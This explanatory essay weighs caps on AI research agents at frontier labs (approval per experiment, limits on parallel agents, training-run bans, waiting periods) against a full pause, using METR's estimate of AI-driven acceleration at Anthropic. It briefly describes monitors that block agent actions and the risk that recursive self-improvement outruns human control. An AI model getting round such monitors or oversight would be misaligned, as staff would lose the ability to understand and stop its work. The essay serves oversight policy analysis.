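# Capping the autonomy of AI research agents inside AI companies as a partial alternative to a full pause

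## What would a cap on AI research agents restrict?

A research agent is an AI system that carries out AI research over many steps inside the company that develops it. It writes code, launches experiments, reads the results and tries again. Anthropic and OpenAI, two American companies that build frontier models (the most capable models of their day), run large numbers of these agents. The resulting models become the next round's research agents. A cap is a rule that limits what research agents may do, or how much of it, while letting their work continue, whereas a full pause would stop all AI-driven work on making future models more capable.

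Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI models help build better models, but people use the term for two different situations. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay of June 2026, it means an AI system that designs and develops its own successor entirely by itself, which the company wrote it had not achieved. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used the term more loosely in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he wrote that recursive self-improvement was already starting across the industry. The looser sense matters more for caps, because a cap restricts the loop while people are still involved in it. Amodei worries that the loop "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". The evaluation nonprofit METR has since found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei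 outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei also wrote that pacing AI development does not mean halting it, and caps likewise fall between unrestricted development and a full pause.

### One idea's way through a laboratory

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a simplified account of how a company makes a model in two broad stages. The company first builds a very large computer and uses it to pretrain the model, which means training it to predict an enormous body of data. It then brings out particular abilities with methods such as finetuning (more training on chosen examples) and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

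Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would get better at mathematics if reinforcement learning rewarded it for catching its own mistakes. Theory will not settle whether she is right, so she has to test whether the idea works. RAND, an American policy research institute, pointed out in 2024 that AI progress comes mostly from experiments.

First, somebody has to decide that a research problem deserves any time. People still make nearly all of these decisions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people set the company's research priorities and that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of its agents' output. Agents show some skill at smaller choices. Anthropic collected 129 moments in which one of its researchers had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed its models only the work up to that point, and had a separate copy of Claude (Anthropic's family of models)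 judge whose next step was better. The judge preferred the step from the best model of April 2026 64% of the time. But Anthropic had picked those moments because the person's choice had room for improvement. On 127 other moments, where the person had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestion only about 20% of the time. In both sets, people had chosen the research problems.

People have withdrawn furthest from the next stage, writing code. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. An engineer gives the model a goal, and it works out how to reach it. An automated reviewer reads each proposed change before it is merged. People also review code, but Anthropic described human review as a new bottleneck.

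The researcher then tests the idea in an experiment that uses far less compute (computing power) than a full model needs. Agents can run this part more or less alone if somebody sets the goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold speedup as a real-world training gain, because it depends on how inefficient the starting code was.

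In a longer trial, Anthropic gave agents more freedom. It asked them to study whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in safety research (research meant to make models better understood, better behaved or more secure). The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with one another. Their goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own score and the score the strong model reaches when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric.

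The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which illustrates why people still do most of the next two steps, analysis and the decision to scale up. An agent can tabulate what happened in the maths experiment, but someone also has to judge whether a gain on a small model will hold on a large one. Anthropic counts judging which results to trust among the areas where people still outperform AI. The decision to scale up also has to be selective, because Anthropic's staff now have far more ideas and tools than the company has capacity to pursue, and a frontier model can incorporate only so many additions.

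If the idea is selected, it goes into a core training run. A training run is any computing job that changes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), from a small trial to the training of a frontier model. People decide to start the large runs, and agents increasingly monitor and repair them. OpenAI lists monitoring runs among the uses of agents that grew notably between January and August 2026. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade once began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer asked Claude to investigate, giving it little more than some text and access to the computers. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to one debugging setting and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that this would normally take a person two to three days.

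Testing overlaps with training. Researchers write evaluations that measure performance, and they look for unsafe behaviour during the training run. Agents can help write and run these tests, but at OpenAI people decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. The company then uses the new model internally, sometimes before customers have access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Researchers use it to write the code for their next idea, which starts the cycle again.

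### Assisted and autonomous work

Much of the argument about caps concerns how much AI research an agent does by itself. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, split AI research into more than sixty tasks in _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026) and proposed a scale from AL0 to AL5 for rating each one. Anthropic adopted the scale for its research automation index, which it published in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

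| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| AL0 | AI contributes nothing. |
| AL1, marginal | AI is handy for a lookup or for polishing a write-up; the work itself stays the same. |
| AL2, assists | AI speeds up parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything. |
| AL3, collaborates | AI does large pieces under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces up. |
| AL4, leads | AI does most of the task from a broad request; a person supervises, corrects the course and approves the output. |
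| AL5, autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. |

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reported that Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August 2026 and none of the work it measured at AL5. At AL5, a system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and build, test and deploy a solution.

The scale calls only its top level "autonomous", but the important line for a cap is lower, between AL3 and AL4. Up to AL3, AI assists by doing parts of work that a person directs. At AL4, the agent plans and completes most of the task without a person deciding the steps, so the work is autonomous in the ordinary sense, even though a person approves the result. A rule requiring human approval of finished work would therefore change nothing about AL4 work, which has that approval by definition. To bring AL4 work back to AL3, a rule has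 to require a person to make decisions during the task.

OpenAI uses a job title instead of a scale like Anthropic's. In September 2026 it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Under this definition people choose the problem, but it doesn't specify who chooses the steps, so an intern might work at AL3 on one task and AL4 on another. OpenAI's own data suggest that people still steer the work a lot, since over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours in the preceding six months needed at least one human intervention. The company's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, still under human supervision.

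Neither measure would make a good rule as it stands. Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective, and Anthropic built its index by reviewing internal records such as Slack messages. These methods may be adequate for tracking a trend, but under a ban on AL4 work, two managers could reasonably disagree about whether a project involved "close direction" or "supervision". The caps that people discuss limit things a company can count, such as launches, agents and days.

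### Where each cap acts

If a person had to approve each experiment, the agent in the maths example could draft the reward scheme and write all the code, but it could not start the run until somebody agreed. The approver would decide whether the experiment should happen at all, while Anthropic's existing checks look for dangerous actions. An automated monitor there examines every agent action before it takes effect, and in August 2026 it blocked about one in 47,000, Mint reported. A separate system reads the records afterwards and passes about 50 cases a week to people.

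A limit on parallel agents reduces the labour available for every step of research, especially coding and experiments, but doesn't restrict what each agent can do on its own. In August, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The limit also needs a rule for counting agents, because agents start other agents. OpenAI includes subagents further down the chain when it measures how many agents a researcher runs at once.

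The effect of a ban on starting training runs depends heavily on how "training run" is defined. Under the broad definition above, the ban would stop nearly every experiment an agent could launch on the maths idea, because training even a tiny model changes its weights. It would also have stopped Anthropic's speed trial, in which the agent repeatedly runs code that trains a small model. With a size threshold, all of that work could continue, and the ban would apply only to large runs, which people mostly decide on already.

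A waiting period bars a company from using a new model for capability research, which aims to make future models more capable, for a fixed time after training. The company can still use older models for that research. Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period in November 2026, well short of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommended.

| Rule | Where it acts | What it restricts | What it leaves free |
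|---|---|---|---|
| Approval per experiment | Between code and experiment | Tests that no person has agreed to | Proposals, coding, analysis, the number of agents |
| Limit on parallel agents | Every step | The total amount of agent work | What each agent may do, and which model it runs on |
| Ban on starting training runs | Experiment and training run | Agents launching jobs that change weights | Coding, analysis, runs that people launch |
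| Waiting period | Internal use of the new model | Capability research with the newest model | The same research with older models; safety research |
| Full pause | Every step | All AI-driven capability research | Safety research, existing products |

Under any one of the four caps, the maths idea can still reach the next frontier model, perhaps later and perhaps after more people have approved it. Under a full pause, work on the idea stops or, at most, continues without AI. A partial halt can look like a full pause from outside. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, but other research continued, so the halt restricted one kind of training and was well short of a full pause.

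A full pause and a waiting period both require someone to separate capability research from safety research, which is difficult in practice because much laboratory work is clearly both. Claude's repair of the crashing training jobs, for example, would help any project that trains models, whatever its purpose.

### Slowing down and staying in charge

A company or a government might want a cap to slow AI progress. Amodei's case for pacing is that capabilities should advance slowly enough for work on preventing the risks to keep up. A company or a government might also want a cap so that people know what the agents are doing and can change or stop it. RAND warned in 2024 that companies which delegate research to agents could lose insight into how their own systems work. By 2026 an Anthropic employee was describing a similar problem in their own daily work, saying that when everything breaks,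 "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

A cap can slow research without improving oversight, or do the reverse. If a company halves the number of its agents, research may well slow down, but staff won't review each experiment more carefully, except perhaps because there are fewer to review. If the company instead requires approval for each experiment when jobs already wait two days for computing time, reviewers can read the proposals during the wait. Staff are then better informed, and research continues at the same pace.

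What a waiting period achieves depends on what staff do during it. Amodei dismissed the 2023 calls for a pause because he could not see what anyone would do with the extra time. He now thinks there is plenty to study, since current models behave in ways that early ones could not. If staff spend the wait testing the new model, they may understand it better before it starts on its successor; otherwise, the wait only delays that work.

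The two aims also call for different evidence. An evaluator could test whether a cap slows research by comparing the rate of progress under the cap with a good estimate of the rate without it. To test whether the cap keeps people in charge, the evaluator could pick a running experiment at random and ask the person responsible what it is for, what result would count against the idea being tested, and how to stop it.

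## How much of the current speed-up comes from AI?

A cap on research agents can remove only the speed that the agents add, so if they add little, even a strict cap would hardly slow research. The best estimate of how much they add comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers only one company. METR estimated that Anthropic was moving at about twice its earlier pace and guessed that AI causes about 80% of the increase. If both numbers are right, removing everything AI has added would slow the company by about 40%. Both numbers are uncertain, the 80% more so than the doubling.

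### What METR measured

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw test scores for unreleased models, internal staff surveys, counts of code, and data on training compute, headcount and spending on agents. They also interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

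The public part of the analysis is based on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number so that models from different years can be compared. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends somewhat on how one does the sums. METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods and other sets of tests, and it also tried dropping certain models. The answers ran from 1.1 to 2.9, although Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, notes that almost every version came out near two. (RSI is short for recursive self-improvement.)

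METR concluded, partly from evidence it could not publish, that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported that the METR team did not fully agree.

The judgement covers "well-specified tasks", such as coding problems with a checkable answer. Nobody knows whether messier work has sped up as much. Anthropic's best models are getting close to full marks on many of the tests, which makes further progress harder to measure. The index may also understate progress, since scores on maths tests have not accelerated much even though AI has begun to solve maths problems that had been open for decades.

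Anthropic's own figures are close to METR's. The technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model gave a speed-up of 1.7, and METR's number is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In August, Anthropic had publicly reported that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the company's private numbers, Rodriguez writes. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

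On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in a stock-market filing that it had met a threshold in its safety policy for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress. This is only weak confirmation of METR's result. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

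### Doubts about the doubling

The philosopher Toby Ord reads METR's line of scores differently. He argues that Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, the scores rise only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* raised a similar worry in the spring, when Mythos was a single data point that might have reflected an increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't sustain. METR's data now include three internal models that outperform anything the public has seen, so the evidence for an acceleration no longer depends on one model. These additions don't answer Ord's argument, which is about how to draw the line through the scores.

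When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up it found also shrank to 1.4. Anthropic may have been partly catching up with its rivals, or its models may have been less tuned to the tests than theirs. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the test scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had not redacted. He may well be right, but outsiders can't check. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*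 (2026). He argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would give away commercial secrets and show other companies how to go faster. METR concedes that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

So METR's reliability matters. METR disclosed that, during its talks with Anthropic, one member of its team received a job offer from the company and declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the person's work. But METR does not seem to have been seeking a dramatic result. The blogger thezvi wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, and has since called his forecast seriously wrong.

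A reader who gives the hidden evidence no weight could reasonably estimate a figure between 1.4 and 1.9. For a cap, the difference matters less than how much of the increase would disappear without the agents.

### Why METR blames AI for most of it

More computing power probably does not explain the speed-up. Anthropic uses much more of it than before, but its compute was already growing during the earlier period, and that growth helped produce the old rate of progress. Compute could explain a faster rate only if it had started growing faster, and METR, which had the company's training figures, is confident that it did not.

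A hiring spree, a lot of new data or a research breakthrough could also have started the acceleration, but as Rodriguez summarizes the argument, none of these explains why it has lasted. The timing also fits AI, since the scores began to climb faster around the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026.

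However, timing alone is weak evidence, and METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. Epoch AI found an earlier industry-wide acceleration around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. Companies were also doing more reinforcement learning and using more compute for each answer. People could have made all of these changes without research agents. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind METR's 80%, so outsiders can't see how METR separated such causes from AI's contribution.

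Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who works at OpenAI, reported two objections to the study in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. Sceptics, including David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, said that it lacked empirical rigour, largely because of the redactions, or that Anthropic's progress seems to follow its spending on compute, which is growing even faster. Ball added that METR had ruled out only training compute. Anthropic's coding, experiment design and data analysis run on inference compute, the computing power that runs a finished model, and every frontier company has expanded this enormously.

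The point about inference is correct, but it weakens METR's conclusion less than it seems to, because research agents run on much of that compute. If Anthropic became faster because it had enough compute to run tens of thousands of agents, the agents still did the work, and a cap on them would still remove that speed-up. But people could keep using extra compute for experiments after the agents were gone, so any speed-up from it belongs in the other 20%, or makes that 20% too small.

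### Why staff estimates of 12x are weak evidence

Anthropic's employees give much larger estimates. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, on average. That was double what staff had estimated for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered them with little effort, and because a gain for one person does not translate into the same gain for the company.

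Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains what such claims would mean if taken literally. A fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic would be just as happy with no AI help if its technical staff could each do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings, thinking and writing as well as coding. The essay calls it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was worth that much. A literal twelvefold gain would be equivalent to twelve hours of work in every hour, and it would be surprising if that only doubled Anthropic's pace.

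Even careful people can misjudge how much AI helps them. In METR's survey of AI use (2026), the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work had increased by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. This gap could exist because AI changes what people choose to do. Suppose an agent produces a chart in five minutes that would have taken a researcher an hour. She has saved 55 minutes only if she would otherwise have made the chart. If not, the gain is the value of the chart, which may be small. METR's employees gave the lowest answers of any group in the survey, perhaps because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

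METR had made a related complaint in May, in its review of Anthropic's February risk report (2026). That report also cited a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

Self-reported productivity in the polls also doubled within months, which is hard to reconcile with the company's measured progress. The estimate from the index rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when METR added the newest models. The index covers a whole year and would react slowly to a recent change, so this doesn't prove the polls wrong. But anyone who used the polls to estimate the effect of a cap would be far off.

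Counts of code are also an imperfect measure of the speed-up. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024, but the company said this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, found that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models all imply that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion. Even if he is right, doubling researchers' output can yield much less than twice the progress for the company when something else, such as compute, is scarce.

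### Assisted work, and the 26% that Claude leads

Staff told METR that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people. Claude cannot yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life". This seems to conflict with Anthropic's own measurement, in which Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

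Much of the conflict comes from differences in wording. METR was writing about *fully* autonomous contributions, which are close to AL5 on Epoch AI's scale. The 26% is AL4 work, which a person still supervises, and METR's description is consistent with that much supervised work.

The two findings also measure different things. Anthropic's index estimates the share of work that agents lead, while METR was describing where the speed comes from. Agents that lead a quarter of a company's work could supply much less than a quarter of its progress if they mostly get the routine jobs, or more than a quarter if they lead the work that had been holding everything else up. Neither Anthropic nor METR has published a figure that would show which is the case.

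Anthropic's progress sped up from October 2025, but in February 2026 Claude was still leading under 1% of the work. So almost none of the extra speed in roughly the first four months can have come from work that Claude led. It came from AI-assisted work or from causes unrelated to AI. The share of work that Claude leads has grown very quickly since February, so the sources of the speed-up in October 2026 may already differ from the average over the year.

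### How much a cap could remove

If Anthropic's rate of progress was 1.0 in 2025 and is 2.0 now, the increase is 1.0. METR guesses that AI causes 80% of that increase, or 0.8. If Anthropic lost all of that 0.8, its rate would fall by 40%, to 1.2, and progress that now takes a year would take 20 months. That would be a large delay, but Anthropic would still progress slightly faster than it did in 2025.

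In general, if *S* is the speed-up and *a* is the share of the extra speed that is due to AI, the cut is *a*(*S* − 1)/*S*. In the table, *a* is 80% and *S* varies.

| Speed-up | Basis | Rate without AI's addition | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Low figure that would not surprise METR | 1.06 | 18% |
| 1.4 | Ord's reading; METR's result with all developers' models | 1.08 | 23% |
| 2.0 | METR's main judgement | 1.20 | 40% |
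| 3.0 | High figure that would not surprise METR | 1.40 | 53% |

The share matters as much as the speed-up. If AI causes only half of a doubling, the cut falls from 40% to 25%.

This arithmetic adds the causes together, which assumes that removing AI's part would leave the rest unchanged. In practice the causes depend on each other. One Anthropic researcher told METR that colleagues had found very promising directions only because they could try ten ideas with Claude and see which worked. Those discoveries needed both the people's ideas and Claude's tests. If the causes are instead multiplied, and AI is assigned 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale, removing AI lowers the rate from 2 to about 1.15, a cut of 43%. So for METR's central figures the choice of formula makes little difference. It would matter more if the causes depended strongly on each other, because removing the agents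 would then also waste some of the people, data and compute that had been working with them.

Another reason not to treat 40% as an absolute ceiling is that the old rate of 1.0 already includes some help from AI. Anthropic's staff used AI during the baseline period, when the company introduced Claude Code, its coding agent. A rule that took away all AI help, including what engineers had in 2025, could push the rate below 1.2.

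Most caps would take away much less. One possible rule would allow assisted work but forbid agents to lead. If led work supplies 26% of AI's contribution, in line with its share of the work, this rule would cut the rate from 2.0 to about 1.8, or by about 10%. That estimate assumes nobody does the work another way, but a researcher who could no longer hand over a whole task would probably direct Claude through it piece by piece and keep part of the gain. However, if agents mostly lead tasks that nobody has time to direct, the company would lose those tasks altogether.

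### Whether the share will grow

The same rule would slow research more in a laboratory where agents led more of the work. Suppose Anthropic's rate reached 3.0, AI caused 90% of the extra 2.0, and half of AI's part came from work that agents led. Forbidding agents to lead could then lower the rate by up to 0.9, or 30%. A company that adopted the rule today would lose little speed at first but more each year, so it might agree to the rule easily and later find it hard to keep.

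Whether AI research accelerates out of control depends on how much each better model speeds up the work of building the next one. The technologist Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026) that this feedback loop is too weak to produce runaway acceleration. In a weak loop, for example, a better model might speed up research by 10%, the extra research might produce a model that adds another 8%, and the model after that might add 6.4%. Each gain is four-fifths of the last, so the total speed-up approaches 50% and research settles at a steady, faster pace. If each gain were larger than the one before, the pace would keep climbing until another resource ran short.

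Ball uses "strong recursion" for recursive self-improvement in the strict sense, where AI develops its successor by itself. "Weak recursion" requires only that a technology help to make more of itself, as railways carried the materials for more railways. He considers METR's study good evidence of weak recursion but sees almost no evidence of the strong kind, since people at Anthropic probably still specify most of the tasks. That seems right for 2026. But weak recursion can bring a large speed-up too, as Ball says. A ban on agents leading research would not restrict the AI-assisted work behind that speed-up.

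METR's figure of 1.9 cannot settle the argument with Naam, because it is an average over one year, and a loop about to level off could produce it as easily as one still gaining strength. METR did see signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and it found no significant bottleneck that would stop progress within the next year. It was not confident about the bottlenecks, having changed its mind about them several times during the eleven weeks.

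## When does a cap slow research, and by how much?

By METR's central figures, Anthropic's research pace would fall by about 40% if it lost everything AI has added. A cap would cause only part of that loss, and how much depends mostly on what the company runs short of first.

### The tightest constraint

Imagine a laboratory whose agents propose 4,000 experiments a day. A new rule requires staff to approve each one, and they can review 2,000 a day. The laboratory has only enough chips to run 1,500 a day, so it runs 1,500 with or without the rule. The rule takes staff time but doesn't slow the experiments.

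Now suppose the laboratory buys more chips and can run 3,000 a day. Under the rule it runs only 2,000, so the same rule now cuts output by a third.

The number of experiments a laboratory runs is the smallest of three numbers: how many it can propose, how many it can approve and how many its chips can run. A cap is binding if it allows fewer experiments, *c*, than the laboratory would run without it, *m*. A binding cap removes a share 1 − *c*/*m* of the experiments, and a cap that isn't binding removes none.

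| Experiments the chips can run | Without the rule | With the rule | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 0% |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0% |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 33% |
| 4,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 50% |
| 6,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 50% |

In the last row, the agents have run out of proposals, so the extra chips make no difference with or without the rule. This also means the effects of separate caps don't add together. If approvals already limit the laboratory to 2,000, a second rule that cuts proposals from 4,000 to 2,500 has no additional effect.

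A cap can slow research even when staff approve more experiments per workday than the chips can run in a day. Suppose staff approve 2,000 experiments a day, five days a week, and the smaller set of chips can run 1,500 a day, seven days a week. Staff then approve 10,000 experiments a week, while the chips could run 10,500, so the cap reduces the number of experiments by about 5%.

A cap can also start to bind without anyone changing it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year and the staff of frontier companies two- to threefold. If the laboratory's chips grow 3.3-fold a year from 1,500 and approvals stay at 2,000, the cap begins to bind after about three months. If approvals grow 2.5-fold a year along with the staff, it begins to bind after about a year.

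Those dates assume that experiments stay the same size, but they may grow. The compute used in frontier training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If experiments have to grow in step with the models, the chips can run fewer of them each year, and the approval rule never limits how many are run.

Outsiders don't know what constrains research most at any AI company. METR studied possible bottlenecks at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted the analysis, as thezvi noted. There is some evidence that chips are the main constraint. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. But heavy use of chips doesn't prove a shortage.

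Some work is limited by a shortage of experts. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds the simulated tasks that AI companies use for reinforcement learning. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, he says this work depends heavily on human experts, such as the specialists who attack a model to find its weaknesses, and that good ones are hard to hire. A limit on experiments would barely slow a company that was waiting for those specialists, however many chips it had.

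### Amdahl's law

Taking the smallest capacity works for a laboratory in which every stage runs at once. A single project goes through its steps in turn, so the times add up. Amdahl's law, which grew out of the engineer Gene Amdahl's work on computer design, gives the overall speed-up:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here *p* is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, *s* is how many times faster that part becomes, and *S* is the overall speed-up.

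Suppose a project needed 100 days before agents. Agents now do 80 days' worth of the work ten times faster, and people do the other 20 at the old speed. The project takes 20 + 8 = 28 days, so *S* is about 3.6. If a cap then returns a tenth of all the work to human speed, *p* falls from 0.8 to 0.7, the project takes 30 + 7 = 37 days, and *S* falls to about 2.7. A cap on a tenth of the work therefore slows research by about a quarter.

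The loss is so large because agents had squeezed those ten days of work into one. The cap adds nine days to a project that had shrunk to 28. As agents get faster, the same cap costs more:

| Speed of agents on their part | Speed-up without the cap | Speed-up with the cap | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.67 | 1.54 | 8% |
| 10× | 3.57 | 2.70 | 24% |
| 100× | 4.81 | 3.26 | 32% |
| Unlimited | 5.00 | 3.33 | 33% |

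The bottom row gives the ceiling, 1/(1 − *p*). If people must do a fifth of the work at the old speed, no agent can make the project more than five times faster. Training runs can impose a similar ceiling. They can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper whose authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. If a company releases a model every six months and three of those months go to a training run that agents can't shorten, even instant research would only double the pace of releases.

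Without a cap, the share of research work that only people can do may shrink. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research with a human-only share of tasks that falls by a fixed percentage for every 1% improvement in the technology. By Amdahl's law, research can speed up by at most 5 times when people do 20% of the work, 10 times when they do 10%, and 20 times when they do 5%. A rule that permanently reserves a tenth of the work for people would not slow a laboratory today if people there already do a fifth. Once they would otherwise do less than a tenth, the rule would keep the speed-up from exceeding 10 times.

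Progress can also stall without a cap if agents help with only some parts of research. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". In one of their examples, a model needs two processes, and AI makes only one of them more efficient. The total cost falls quickly at first, until nearly all of it comes from the process that AI hasn't improved. Some improvements also have a natural limit. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can at best become twice as fast. If work is about to stall anyway, a cap would slow it a lot in the first months but only a little after that.

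Amdahl's law also shows how Anthropic's staff could feel 12 times as productive while the company moved only about twice as fast. Both numbers would be right if AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and didn't speed up the rest. METR gave the staff's answers very little weight, though, so this is only an illustration.

A cap may slow research less than it appears to, because agents often need human help anyway. Naam points out that OpenAI's models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time on research tasks that would take a person under 15 minutes. If failures are independent, an agent would complete ten such tasks in a row without help only about 22% of the time. If a rule required a person to step in after every tenth task, the agent would usually have needed help during those ten tasks already.

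Some caps add waiting time but no extra work. If the 28-day project needs five approvals and each takes a day, it finishes in 33 days, a 15% cut in speed. If the agents work on another project during those five days, each project still finishes later, but the laboratory completes as many projects as before.

### Can chips replace researchers?

Laboratories can partly substitute chips and agents for each other, which the arithmetic so far has not taken into account. A laboratory that is short of chips can have its agents design each experiment more carefully, and one that is short of agents can run many crude variants and see what works. The more easily a laboratory can replace its agents' work with extra experiments, the less a cap on agents slows its research.

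Economists measure how easily a company can replace one input with another using the elasticity of substitution, σ. This is the percentage by which the company changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to chips and the company responds by using 2% more chips per researcher, σ is 2. At σ = 0 the company needs the inputs in fixed proportions, as a car needs four wheels. Inputs are called complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

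A common formula for research effort *F* uses compute *K*, research labour *L* (people and agents together) and a weight γ:

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

If σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, *F* has an upper limit that research can't exceed, however many agents are added and however capable they are. There is no such limit if σ is 1 or higher.

The main published estimates for AI laboratories come from Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They estimated wages, headcounts, chip rental prices and compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 company-year observations. When they measured compute as raw computing power, σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, was 2.58, so chips and researchers look like strong substitutes. When they instead counted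 the near-frontier experiments that the compute could support, σ was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would make experiments and researchers perfect complements.

The same data can give opposite answers depending on how the price of compute is measured. Throughout the period, the companies spent a growing share of their money on compute, while raw computing power got much cheaper relative to wages. When people buy so much more of a cheaper good that its share of their spending rises, they are usually using it in place of something else. But frontier models grew even faster than chips got cheaper, so the price of one experiment near the frontier rose faster than wages. If companies spent a growing share on something that was becoming more expensive, they probably couldn't do without it.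 The two estimates therefore differ on whether research needs computing power of any kind or experiments almost as large as the best models.

The data don't show which of them is right. Whitfill and Wu had no measurements of research compute, so they assumed that every company spent a third as much on it as on training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This nearly amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that this estimate in particular could be badly wrong. The estimate that OpenAI put 90% of its research and development compute into experiments suggests a very different ratio, although the two sources may define research and training differently.

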